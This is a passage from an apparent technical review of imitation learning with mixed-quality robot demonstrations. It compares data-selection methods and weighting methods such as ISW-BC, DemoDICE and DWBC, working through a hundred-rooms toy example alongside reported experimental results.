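CUPID needs to run a partly finished policy on the task, which the offline setting rules out. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) replaces these runs with a small validation set of good demonstrations. Its method, QoQ, estimates how much each training example would reduce the policy's error on that set. It computes the gradient of log π(a|s) for every training step and every validation step, scales each gradient to length 1, and takes the dot product of each training gradient with each validation gradient. A training step's score is its highest dot product with any validation step. QoQ averages these scores over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages.

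Taking the highest value rather than the average avoids penalizing a demonstration of grasping for failing to teach carrying. Keeping whole trajectories also matters, because when Lee and colleagues selected individual steps, they got many copies of the grasping moment and few examples of how to get there.

In simulation, QoQ selected training steps from 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in the right bin. With 10 successful demonstrations for validation, 99.4 per cent of the steps it selected came from successful attempts, and the resulting policy succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time. The best competing selection method reached 76.0 per cent. On a real robot grasping a banana, with 60 successes and 40 failures to train on, QoQ's policy succeeded in 86.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best competitor.

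Most of these datasets include outright failures, which are clearly bad to clone. In the two tasks above, Lee and colleagues also set the number of demonstrations to keep equal to the true number of successes, which a user may not know. In one test without failures, they selected half of 80 demonstrations with a peach, a mango and two packaged snacks to train a policy for handling a banana. The policy succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time, well above one trained on all 80.

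Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also rely on trial runs but use them more simply. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
2. Run each copy on the task and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether the attempt it came from succeeded. Use attempts by the last copy to choose between classifiers trained on attempts by earlier ones.
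4. Apply the classifier to the original demonstrations, average its predictions over each one, and discard those below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested this on six mixtures of demonstrations for the nut-and-peg task. Some demonstrations came from a skilled person and the rest from scripted programs that gripped the nut in a different place, and all were successful. Training on everything gave an average success rate of 79.9 per cent, and training on the filtered data gave 94.4. Adding the policy's own successful attempts to the full dataset gave 88.2, so the trial runs helped as extra training data, but helped more when used for filtering. Ten runs per saved copy of the policy were enough to reach 92.0. Choosing the classifier without attempts from a different copy lowered the result to 88.5, because the classifier then fitted peculiarities of one copy's behaviour.

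On four real tasks, training on filtered data gave gains of 15 to 40 percentage points over training on everything. A fifth task, filling a cup with jelly beans, used 100 expert demonstrations and 124 from a crowd of volunteers. The policy trained on all 224 never completed the task, while the one trained on the filtered data completed it in 20 per cent of attempts. Chen and colleagues did not report results for training on the 100 expert demonstrations alone, which would have been the most informative comparison here. They recommend filtering only for the final stage of training, because it can reduce coverage.

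In the hundred rooms, these scores differ in how much they can find out. Suppose the mixed policy makes 100 trial runs, which reach 63 different rooms on average. One run settles a room: a success shows that the chosen door pays, and a failure shows that the other one does. CUPID's score is then positive for every record of the rewarded door in those rooms, negative for every record of the other door, and zero in the 37 rooms without a trial. Deleting the records with negative scores and retraining gives, at p = 0.8,

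0.63 + 0.37 × 0.8 ≈ 0.93

and at p = 0.4 it gives 0.78. These are large improvements over mixed training, but the trials also provide far more information about rewards than ten expert demonstrations do.

With the ten expert records as the validation set, a score based on validation error can separate good records from bad ones only in the 9.6 rooms those records cover. Removing the bad ones there raises the return at p = 0.8 from 0.80 to 0.82. Demo-SCORE's classifier would not work at all in the rooms, because it uses only the state, not the action, and both doors belong to the same state. It requires tasks where different strategies pass through different states.

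### Selecting data from a simulator

Selection can also help when the extra data comes from a simulator whose dynamics differ from the real robot's. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained real robots on a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones. Selecting among the simulated demonstrations raised success rates on three real tasks by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points over using all of them. It also beat a random selection of the same size, so the improvement did not come merely from using fewer simulated demonstrations.

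Zhu and colleagues start from the same influence calculation as CUPID but keep a separate score for each trial run, so every demonstration has a profile of the runs it makes more or less likely. They split this profile into the part that contributes to the overall return and a remainder that shows which runs the demonstration affects. Two demonstrations with the same total score can have very different remainders. Their method, TUCO, adds demonstrations one by one, giving priority to those with a high total score and a remainder that the selection does not yet represent well. CUPID ranks each demonstration separately, so it may fill a dataset with near-copies of the same useful behaviour.

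Simulated data can count as non-expert data even when the demonstrator is excellent, because an action that works in the simulator can fail on the real robot. Discarding the demonstrations that transfer worst removes a systematic error that more data of the same kind would not correct.

### Random subsets as a control

A data selection method can beat another selection method without beating either a random subset or the full dataset. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods against both controls. It used the robomimic tasks Can and Square, with 300 successful human demonstrations each, and made smaller comparisons on Transport. Each method kept 75, 150 or 225 demonstrations and was compared with a random subset of the same size. On a given task, all policies of the same type had the same number of training updates. The main experiments included 267 training runs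 and 44,100 test episodes in total.

Most of the runs used a diffusion policy, the kind that generates actions by removing noise. On Square, the policy trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time. The selected subsets gave the following success rates, in per cent:

| Selection | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest demonstrations | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
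| CUPID | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most varied demonstrations | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Selecting demonstrations often worked better than keeping a random half. Keeping the shorter half beat the random half by 5.8 points, and keeping the half with the least jerky movements reached 77.6. Both improvements over the random half remained statistically significant after a Holm correction, which makes the test stricter when there are many comparisons. CUPID's advantage over random data was not significant after the correction.

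Xu and colleagues found no selected subset that was significantly better than all 300 demonstrations, either for diffusion policies on Can and Square or for an older kind of policy, based on a recurrent neural network, on Square. On Can, full-data training already succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. On Square, the best selection reached 82.4 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its difference from full-data training was −0.9 to +6.4 points. Discarding data on Square could therefore still produce a useful gain, but it is unlikely to produce one as large as those on the specially constructed tasks.

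The subset of the 75 shortest demonstrations is the closest thing in these experiments to expert-only training, with 60 demonstrations by higher-skill operators and only three by lower-skill ones. It scored 63.0 per cent, about the same as 75 random demonstrations and almost 17 points below the full dataset. On Square, then, adding the other 225 demonstrations, many of them by weaker operators, helped much more than selecting a small set mostly from skilled operators. The comparison is a little unfair to the skilled operators because their demonstrations are short. The 75 shortest contain roughly 40 per cent fewer recorded steps than 75 average ones.

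Selecting demonstrations by a poor criterion can give worse results than selecting them at random. The method in the last row of the table selects demonstrations by how much they add to the variety of paths in the dataset. Of the 75 it chose, 51 came from lower-skill operators, whose paths are varied because they wander, and only two came from higher-skill operators. The method scored 41.7, while the three random subsets of the same size that Xu and colleagues drew scored 59.8 to 62.5.

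However, skill labels do not fully explain the differences in performance. Two versions of another variety measure selected the same number of demonstrations from each skill level, but the policies trained on those selections scored 47.0 and 58.0 per cent.

Some scores also turn out to measure something simpler than their names suggest. One published measure of smoothness adds up the energy of the gripper's position signal over all frequencies. Xu and colleagues show that this sum equals

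T² × (mean squared distance from the origin)

where T is the number of recorded samples. The distance term hardly varies between demonstrations of the same task, so the score ranks them almost exactly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.999 on Square. It would not change if someone shuffled the positions into a random order, which would make the movement anything but smooth.

CUPID's scores were also unstable. Xu and colleagues computed them with three separately trained policies, each tested in its own trial runs. The top 75 demonstrations from any two of the resulting rankings shared only 22 to 24 per cent of their combined demonstrations, compared with about 14 per cent for random selections. Averaging the three rankings helps, but the scoring took 36 hours of GPU time before the actual training began.

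### A gain that depended on the evaluation

The gain that Xu and colleagues first found from keeping only the 225 shortest Square demonstrations disappeared when they re-evaluated policies from the same training runs. They had originally tested each policy at several points during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. By that measure, selecting data raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent and the recurrent policy's from 76.0 to 82.7 per cent. They then tested the final policy from each run with 200 attempts. The diffusion policy's success rate was 80.5 per cent with the full data and 79.5 per cent with the selected data, and the recurrent policy's was 67.2 and 66.2 per cent respectively.

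Chance alone can shift measured success rates substantially. If a policy's true success rate is 80 per cent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points over 50 attempts and 2.8 over 200. Reporting the best of several tests biases the rate upward, because the highest result is likely to be a lucky one, and the size of this bias can differ between two training conditions. Xu and colleagues changed the choice of training point, the number of attempts and the random seed for evaluation together, so they cannot say which change reversed the result. The new differences are also too small to show that selection did any harm.

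This affects how much we can trust earlier comparisons. A 10-point gain from discarding data on robomimic is less solid than it looks, because the same policies lose it in a longer test. The problem affects CUPID's simulated results less, because Agia and colleagues averaged over the last ten saved policies instead of choosing the best. Their real-robot results come from only 25 attempts per policy, but a change from 0 to 84 per cent is far too large to be luck.

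The right control also depends on why the data is being selected. Xu and colleagues distinguish three goals: beating a random subset, beating the full dataset, and matching the full dataset's performance with less data. The third goal requires deciding in advance how large a drop in performance is acceptable, because a small experiment can easily miss a real drop.

Language-model training raises the same issue. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 reasoning examples from a pool of 59,000 and examined the effects of quantity, diversity and difficulty separately. If training on the selected examples only matched training on the full pool, the selection would still be a success because it would save most of the training, but the result would not show that the other 58,000 examples were harmful.

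### When a smaller sample from the same source does better

When expert-only training beats mixed training, the result suggests that the non-expert data was harmful but doesn't prove it, because the expert-only dataset is also smaller. Having less data is usually a disadvantage, but not always. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies on datasets that differed only in size, and the smaller dataset gave better results on two tasks.

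Park and Levine's benchmark, OCBench, uses scripted programs to generate demonstrations for simulated robot arms. The programs imitate the smooth movements, varied strategies, and occasional mistakes followed by recovery found in human data. With these programs, Park and Levine could draw unlimited samples from exactly the same distribution. On a task with a single block, 10,000 episodes gave better performance than 50,000, and on a second task, 10,000 did better than 30,000. They repeated each condition with four independently drawn datasets, and the differences were small but statistically significant.

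Researchers had seen similar reversals in driving and robotics, and suspected that the larger datasets contained different or more biased data. That explanation fails here. The counting argument for the hundred rooms can't explain the reversal either, because it implies that more records from the same expert can only improve coverage. The cause must lie in how neural networks fit demonstrations.

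Park and Levine considered three explanations for why the smaller dataset produces better policies. One is that the training objective predicts success poorly. Their policies learn to turn random noise into actions, and the error in that process is only loosely related to how well the robot performs. The squared difference between generated and recorded actions tracks performance better, but it stops improving while performance is still rising, and it does not fully explain the smaller dataset's advantage.

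The reversal is probably not due only to the network being too small to absorb the larger dataset. Park and Levine repeated the experiment with networks four times as large (540 million parameters), and the reversal remained.

They consider a third explanation plausible but have not tested it directly. A policy that fits a small dataset very closely may in effect follow the most similar recorded episode. This keeps it near states it has seen, where its actions are reliable, and so limits compounding error. A policy trained on more data may blend many episodes and drift into states that none of them visited.

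Some indirect evidence supports this. When Park and Levine rescaled the inputs to their policies, policies with almost identical errors on held-out demonstrations performed very differently, and the error on states the policies reached predicted success better. In related experiments, policies kept improving, or did not get worse, long after their error on held-out demonstrations began to rise. Stopping training at the lowest held-out error would have given a substantially worse policy.

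The reversal appeared with tens of thousands of episodes, and it may not matter for small datasets. On Square, Xu and colleagues saw success rise steadily as random subsets grew from 75 to 225 demonstrations and then to the full 300. Still, a simple way to check is to train on a random subset of the mixed data that is the same size as the expert dataset. If the subset also beats the full mixture, dataset size explains at least part of the advantage of expert-only training. If only the expert data beats the full mixture, the non-experts' actions are the more likely cause.

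## Weighting non-expert samples by how expert-like they are

Filtering methods such as CUPID and Demo-SCORE keep or drop whole demonstrations, and both need trial runs. Weighting works offline and gives every recorded step its own weight in the cloning objective:

maximise Σ w(s,a) log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s,a)

Setting every weight to 1 gives mixed training, while setting expert steps to 1 and all others to 0 gives expert-only training. To remedy the losses from mixed training, Li and colleagues propose ISW-BC (importance-sampling-weighted behavioural cloning), which uses a classifier to set the weights between these extremes.

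### Turning a classifier into weights

The classifier, or discriminator, learns to tell expert samples from the dataset as a whole. Its output c(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. Let ρ_E be the frequency of a state-action pair in expert behaviour and ρ_U its frequency in the whole dataset, which includes the expert's own records. The pair then contributes

ρ_E log c + ρ_U log(1 − c)

to the classifier's training objective. The slope, ρ_E/c − ρ_U/(1 − c), is zero at c = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_U), so

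c/(1 − c) = ρ_E/ρ_U

ISW-BC weights each state-action pair by the density ratio ρ_E/ρ_U, where ρ_E is the pair's frequency in expert behaviour and ρ_U is its frequency in the dataset. A pair that is three times as common in expert behaviour as in the dataset gets a weight of three. Each pair's total influence on the policy is then ρ_U × ρ_E/ρ_U = ρ_E, so the policy learns as if all the data came from the expert. This correction is called importance sampling. Li and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the ratio, because estimating ρ_E and ρ_U separately and dividing them would be much harder when states and actions have many dimensions.

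The whole algorithm has four steps:

1. Combine the expert and non-expert data into one dataset.
2. Train the classifier with the expert data as positive examples and the combined dataset as negative ones, averaging over each separately so that the expert data's small size doesn't matter.
3. Compute w = c/(1 − c) for every sample in the combined dataset, and set w to 0 if it is below a cut-off δ.
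4. Clone from the combined dataset with these weights.

In the hundred rooms, each pair of a room and its rewarded door has a frequency of 0.01 under the expert and about 0.01p in the combined data, so its ideal weight is close to 1/p. The other door has weight 0 because the expert never takes it. At p = 0.4, a typical room has 40 records of the rewarded door, each with weight 2.5, and 60 records of the other door, each with weight 0. The policy trained with these weights always picks the rewarded door and scores 1, whereas mixed training scored 0.40.

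The weights don't have to be exact. If the classifier gives the wrong door a weight of 0.1 instead of 0, the policy still picks the rewarded door with probability 100/106, or 0.94. At p = 0.8, that probability is 0.98. Within a room, only the ratio between the two doors' weights matters.

### Why a discriminator that memorises is useless

These ideal weights require knowing what the expert would do in all 100 rooms, but the ten expert records cover only about ten of them. A discriminator that can set its output separately for every pair will fit the recorded frequencies exactly. For a pair missing from the expert data, the recorded ρ_E is zero, so c and the weight are also zero. In a room without an expert record, both doors therefore get zero weight.

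The 10,000 non-expert records then count only in rooms where the expert has already shown the answer. The policy guesses in the other 90.4 rooms and scores 0.55, whatever p is. At p = 0.8, mixed training does much better, scoring 0.80. Li and colleagues prove more generally in their Proposition 2 that, with a discriminator of this kind and δ = 0, ISW-BC learns the same policy as expert-only cloning.

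The discriminator has to generalise to new rooms, but it can't do so in the rooms as described because the rewarded door follows no pattern. Suppose instead that every rewarded door has a brass handle, every other door has a steel one, and the discriminator's only input is the handle. The handle is brass in all ten expert records and in a fraction of about p of the combined data. The discriminator therefore gives brass a weight of 1/p and steel a weight of 0 in every room, including those the expert never entered.

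A policy that took the handle as input could have learned the same rule from the ten expert records alone. So the extra data helps only if recognising a good action is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a robot arm, where a discriminator may need only a rough approximation of the right movement to reject a bad one, while the policy has to output precise joint angles. The policy can learn those angles from the accepted non-expert samples.

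### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues, the positive result for ISW-BC, assumes that the policy can set its probabilities separately in each state. The discriminator, however, computes a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, so it cannot score each pair independently. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the feature weights separates expert-like pairs from the rest. A pair is expert-like if the expert visits the state and would take that action there, regardless of who recorded the pair.

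Even then, training may not find such a setting, because expert-like samples in the non-expert data carry the same negative label as the bad ones. The theorem therefore requires features good enough that the trained discriminator ends up close to a correct separator in spite of these labels. If so, there is a cut-off δ that keeps every expert-like sample and removes all the others, and the imitation gap is at most of order

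|S|H² / (N_E + N_S/μ)

N_S is the number of non-expert episodes. μ is the largest ratio, over all steps and states the expert visits, of how often the expert takes its action to how often the non-expert takes the same action in the same state. Unlike the bound for mixed training, this one has no term that remains as the dataset grows.

In the rooms example, μ = 1/p, so N_S/μ is 8,000 at p = 0.8 and 4,000 at p = 0.4. This is the expected number of non-expert records that show the rewarded door, and the bound treats each as equivalent to one expert demonstration. But μ depends on the worst state. If in one room the non-experts picked the rewarded door only once in 1,000 visits, μ would be 1,000 and N_S/μ would fall to 10, even though the records from the other 99 rooms would be as useful as before.

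The theorem gives no method for finding suitable features or the right δ. Li and colleagues tested a version with neural networks and δ = 0, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. This version removes no samples and relies on bad ones getting small weights.

### Weights from the policy's own probabilities

An older method, Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations (BCND) by Sasaki and Yamashina, requires no separate expert dataset. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) describes BCND's weight as π′(a|s), the probability of the recorded action under an earlier policy cloned from the same data. Common actions therefore get more weight than rare ones.

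In a room where 80 of 100 records show the rewarded door, the earlier policy picks that door with probability 0.8. Cloning again with BCND's weights gives

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

and another round gives 0.985. At p = 0.4, the same two rounds lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.31 and then 0.23. BCND thus moves gradually towards the most common action, with the same benefit and the same danger as picking it outright. This is why Xu, Zhan and colleagues say that it needs expert data to make up the majority of the dataset.

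The type of error matters too. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) introduces a competing method, Counter-BC, and tests it against BCND with human participants and three kinds of simulated demonstrator. It reports that BCND sometimes beat Counter-BC when the simulated demonstrator usually took the best action and occasionally a random one, but not with the other kinds of demonstrator.

### Matching the expert's behaviour with a penalty

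DemoDICE, by Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, starts from the occupancy measure instead of individual actions. It looks for a policy whose occupancy measure ρ_π stays close to the expert's and also, with a strength α, to that of the non-expert data. As *CEIL* (2023) writes it, the objective is to maximise

−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) − α KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_β)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and ρ_β describes the non-expert data. The second term is there because the policy gets no trials, so behaviour far from anything in the data would be untested.

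The algorithm has three stages, which *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out: a discriminator provides a substitute reward, a value network learns from that reward, and the policy learns by weighted cloning. The substitute reward is the logarithm of the density ratio. Solving the optimisation with the whole dataset as the reference gives a weight for each step proportional to

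exp([log(ρ_E/ρ_U) + γV(s′) − V(s)] / (1 + α))

where s′ is the next state and V comes from the value network. Unlike ISW-BC's weight, this one depends on where the action led as well as on how expert-like it looks. Kim and colleagues also reduce the problem to a convex optimisation, which is more stable than the usual contest between a policy and a discriminator.

The penalty can pull the learned policy away from the expert's. Suppose that, in a single room, an expert picks the rewarded door 99 per cent of the time and a non-expert picks it 40 per cent of the time. With α = 1, the policy that maximises the objective gives each door a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the two demonstrators' probabilities. It picks the rewarded door with probability 0.89, no matter how much data there is. A smaller α moves this closer to 0.99. Li and colleagues describe this problem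 when they say that DemoDICE and DWBC use regularised weights that may fail to recover the expert's policy even with infinite samples. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* similarly argues that matching the data's distribution exactly is too conservative when the data is highly sub-optimal.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with DemoDICE, replaces DemoDICE's penalty with a constraint. The learner has two small sets of demonstrations, one fast but possibly unsafe and the other safe but possibly slow, plus a large unlabelled dataset. Its policy imitates the fast demonstrators as closely as it can while using only state-action pairs that the safe demonstrators might also produce, however rarely. In the room above, the same rule would let the policy copy the expert's 99 per cent, because the non-expert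 sometimes uses each door.

On 38 simulated tasks, DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 and had the best return of any safe method on 19. A version of DemoDICE that used the safe demonstrations as its reference met the limit on 32 tasks but had the best return on only 9. One would expect this if the penalty makes a policy copy the safe demonstrators' slowness along with their caution. On a real mobile robot, DexDICE reached its goal in all 10 trials without coming too close to an obstacle. Another version of DemoDICE succeeded in 8 of 10, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence that DexDICE is better.

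### Expert samples hidden in the non-expert data

If a large non-expert dataset contains some expert behaviour, a classifier that treats all of it as negative learns partly from wrong labels. DWBC (discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning), the method of Xu, Zhan and colleagues, handles this with positive-unlabelled learning. Let η now be the share of expert samples hidden in the non-expert data. The discriminator, with output d, minimises

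η E_expert[−log d] + E_non-expert[−log(1 − d)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − d)]

where E stands for an average over the named dataset. The second term pushes the output down on all non-expert data, including the hidden expert samples. The third term subtracts an estimate of what those hidden samples contribute, which leaves roughly the loss on genuine non-expert samples. Users have to choose η themselves.

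DWBC also trains the discriminator and the policy together. Xu, Zhan and colleagues give an example where the expert dataset covers only the later part of the task, while the non-expert data contains the early part of some expert trajectories. A discriminator that uses only states and actions might reject every early step because the states look unlike those in the expert data. DWBC also gives the discriminator the policy's log π(a|s), so a good policy can help it identify good actions in such states. The policy clones non-expert samples with weight 1/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output.

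Xu, Zhan and colleagues restrict d to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the weight of a non-expert sample lies between 1.11 and 10. Even a sample that the discriminator firmly rejects keeps some influence. With a perfect discriminator, a room without an expert record gives the following probabilities of picking the rewarded door:

| Non-expert picks the rewarded door with probability | Ideal density-ratio weights | DWBC's weights |
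|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same floor softens the failure described in Proposition 2. A discriminator that only memorises gives both doors in such a room the lowest output, and so the same weight of 1.11. The policy then copies the non-experts' proportions instead of guessing. DWBC therefore falls back on mixed training, while ISW-BC falls back on expert-only training. Mixed training is better at p = 0.8 and worse at p = 0.4. Adding log π(a|s) as an input to the discriminator could make the two weights differ, probably in favour of the more popular door, because the policy gives that door a higher probability.

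### How the weighted methods perform

Li and colleagues compared ISW-BC with DemoDICE and DWBC on four MuJoCo tasks, with one expert trajectory each, and on five Atari games, with 50,000 expert frames each. They used two kinds of non-expert data. The replay data comes from the training history of the agent that produced the expert data, and much of it is close to expert quality. The noisy data contains samples whose actions they had replaced with random ones. The scores are averages on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100:

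| Method | MuJoCo, replay | MuJoCo, noisy | Atari, replay | Atari, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-only cloning | 38 | 38 | 32 | 32 |
| Mixed cloning | 92 | 35 | 50 | 27 |
| DemoDICE | 94 | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| DWBC | 44 | 62 | 7 | 16 |
| ISW-BC | 94 | 69 | 50 | 36 |

With the replay data, weighting improves very little on mixed cloning. With the noisy data, mixed cloning does worse than expert-only cloning in both columns, and ISW-BC is the only weighted method that beats expert-only cloning in both. Its lead over DWBC on MuJoCo comes from HalfCheetah and Walker, while DWBC does better on Ant and Hopper.

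The noisy MuJoCo data is close to the ideal case for a density ratio, which is used to find expert samples hidden in other data. Ten of the trajectories are clean expert trajectories and 5 are corrupted, so two thirds of the "non-expert" data is unlabeled expert data and the rest is random. The experiment doesn't show how well ISW-BC would use consistently mediocre demonstrations. A run on the 11 clean trajectories alone would have shown how much of the possible improvement the discriminator achieved.

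Li and colleagues also tested image classification, a one-step problem like the rooms. The images span ten classes and six styles, such as photographs and sketches. Each style in turn served as the expert data, with the other five as the extra data. ISW-BC averaged 85.2 per cent accuracy, against 84.1 for training on the expert style alone and 83.6 for mixed training. It beat expert-only training on five of the six styles.

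Later comparisons are less favourable to weighting. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, DWBC and DemoDICE did worse than mixed cloning on MuJoCo. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, tested both weighting methods on eight tasks, including parking a car and hammering a nail with a robot hand. Expert-only cloning succeeded in 71.8 per cent of attempts on average, DemoDICE in 69.8 and DWBC in 67.1. DWBC was worse than expert-only cloning on five of the eight tasks.

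DemoDICE's results varied most. It raised success from 54.8 to 82.0 per cent on a task where the robot closes a box, but lowered it from 34.4 to 3.6 per cent on a task where it pushes two blocks to two targets. Yang and colleagues suggest that weighting by resemblance to the expert can be brittle when a task has several correct solutions, as the blocks task does. The type of policy mattered more on that task than any weighting, since a diffusion policy trained on the expert data alone succeeded 83.6 per cent of the time.

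Weighting may be more useful when the expert data is impure. In another test, Yang and colleagues used an automatic filter to assemble "expert" sets for two tasks and varied its strictness. On the sweeping task, when only 23 per cent of the set was genuine expert data, DemoDICE scored 66.7 and cloning the set scored 53.3. At 84 per cent, DemoDICE scored 80.7 and cloning 94.7. On the box task, DemoDICE led by 15 points at the lowest purity but had no lead at the highest. DWBC also went from ahead of cloning to behind it on the sweeping task, but on the box task it was behind at every purity level.

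Yang and colleagues argue that a single number per sample gives too little information about what went wrong. Their method uses short text labels that describe how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how to correct it. A language model trained on these labels then helps to train the policy. With the same kind of policy network, the method averaged 79.2 per cent on the eight tasks. The labels come from hand-written rules for each task, so the method uses human knowledge that DWBC and DemoDICE don't use.

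### Useful samples that do not look expert-like

A density ratio measures how closely a sample resembles the expert's data, so it can give no weight to samples that would improve the policy. Suppose each room has a third door with a reward of 0.7, and the non-experts nearly always choose it. An ideal discriminator gives those samples a weight of 0 because the expert never uses that door. But in any room the expert hasn't demonstrated, a policy that guesses among the three doors gets an average reward of 0.57, so copying the non-experts would improve it.

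*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each recorded action with the current policy instead of with the expert. Its method, ILMAR, trains a discriminator to estimate the probability C that the recorded action has a positive advantage under the current policy. The action's weight is C if C is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. While the policy still chooses doors at random, records of the 0.7 door have a high weight. Once the policy's average reward in a room exceeds 0.7, their weight there should be 0.

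ILMAR has no rewards for comparing actions, so it assumes that the expert's actions are better than the policy's and that any recorded action is better than a random one. It does not compare expert and non-expert actions directly, because the two datasets rarely contain the same state. The discriminator also has a second training signal, the meta-goal. ILMAR updates the policy using the discriminator's current sample weights, measures how probable the updated policy makes the expert's actions, and changes the discriminator in the direction that would have made them more probable.

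ILMAR's assumption that recorded actions are better than random ones can mislead it in the original two-door rooms. In a room without an expert record, ILMAR can only compare recorded doors with randomly chosen ones. These comparisons mostly favor the door recorded more often, so ILMAR will tend to choose it, which is right at p = 0.8 and wrong at p = 0.4. The assumption is safer with typical robot data, because a clumsy human movement is usually much better than a random one. Fan and colleagues report that ILMAR clearly outperformed earlier methods on a range of tasks.

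*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) introduces ROIDA, which trains a positive-unlabelled discriminator similar to DWBC's and gives each sample the reward log(d/(1 − d)), where d is the discriminator's output. Restricting d to between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps the rewards between −2.2 and 2.2. ROIDA then uses non-expert samples in two ways. First, the policy clones samples that score above a threshold, weighting each by its reward. Second, ROIDA learns a Q-function for these rewards from the whole dataset and trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values.

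Suppose a robot has left the expert's path, and the data contains two actions from its current state. Neither resembles anything the expert did, so both have a reward of −2.2. One leads back to the path, where every later step earns 2.2, and the other leads to more unfamiliar states, where every later step earns −2.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action has a Q-value of −2.2 + 0.9 × 22, or 17.6, and the second has −22. Weighted cloning alone would ignore both samples, but the Q-function uses them because they show where each action leads.

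In the hundred rooms this doesn't help, because an episode ends after one choice. Ghosh and colleagues report that ROIDA performed consistently in seven simulated environments as the share of expert data in the extra dataset varied. The results of earlier methods such as DWBC depended heavily on that share. ILID, from *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024), also drops the requirement that good behaviour resemble the few expert demonstrations.

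### Making the discriminator more stable

With a handful of expert samples and a million others, a discriminator can be unreliable, especially early in training. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, add a penalty that pulls its output towards a rough estimate made in advance. They fit one simple policy and one smooth distribution of states to the expert data, and another pair to the non-expert data. Multiplying the two parts of each pair gives an estimated frequency for any state and action, p_E for the expert and p_S for the non-experts. The penalty is the squared difference between the discriminator's output and

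p_E / (p_E + p_S)

and its influence declines as training goes on. In their tests, the discriminator converged faster and more steadily with the penalty, mainly when expert data was scarce.

Their method, RAIL, used expert data and a mixture of lower-quality data, including random behaviour, on four MuJoCo tasks. Without disturbances, RAIL averaged 97.3 and plain cloning 97.4. With strong random noise added to the observed state, cloning fell to 5.8 and RAIL to 49.8. The best competing method, which generates corrective examples from a learned model of the dynamics, averaged 35.1. Yoon and Seo also found that extra data with broad coverage, even from random policies, was more useful than near-expert data alone.

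The results support using varied extra data when a policy has to cope with disturbances. They are weaker evidence for the penalty, because the comparison left out ISW-BC and DWBC, which could have used the same extra data. The penalty also wouldn't solve the problem in the rooms. In a room without an expert record, the advance estimate of the expert's frequency is zero for both doors, so the penalty pulls the discriminator towards the memorised answer that made it useless.

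### Estimating quality from who recorded what

Sometimes there is no expert dataset, but the records show who produced each demonstration. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this information can be enough to separate good behaviour from bad. Its method, LEOS-IL, assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. A classifier learns to predict who produced each state-action pair, and pairs that come disproportionately from the better demonstrators are probably good. Since nobody knows at first who the better demonstrators are, the method starts with random skill estimates and alternates between scoring the pairs and updating the estimates.

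Suppose two visitors each record 50 choices in every room. Anna picks the rewarded door 40 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent. A typical room then has 25 records of the rewarded door, 20 of them Anna's, and 75 of the other door, 30 of them Anna's. Most records show the wrong door, so a majority vote fails almost everywhere. But Anna's share of the records is 80 per cent for the rewarded door and 40 per cent for the other, so choosing the door with the higher share gives the right answer in nearly all 100 rooms.

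The shares alone don't show which group of doors is the good one, because the data would look the same if Ben were the better visitor and the rewards were behind the other doors. One expert record is enough to identify the good doors throughout the building. Similarly, in LEOS-IL an expert checks between one and five of the method's predictions, and the method reverses all its predictions if most of those checked are wrong. The method would have no difference in skill to learn from if the two visitors were equally skilled.

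The experiments used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 samples each. When between 10 and 90 per cent of a demonstrator's samples were good, the errors in the estimated skill levels were below 0.004. When only 5 to 15 per cent of every demonstrator's samples were good, the errors ranged from about 0.03 to 0.13, in some cases as large as the skill levels. Only 43 to 79 per cent of the samples that LEOS-IL labelled good were actually good.

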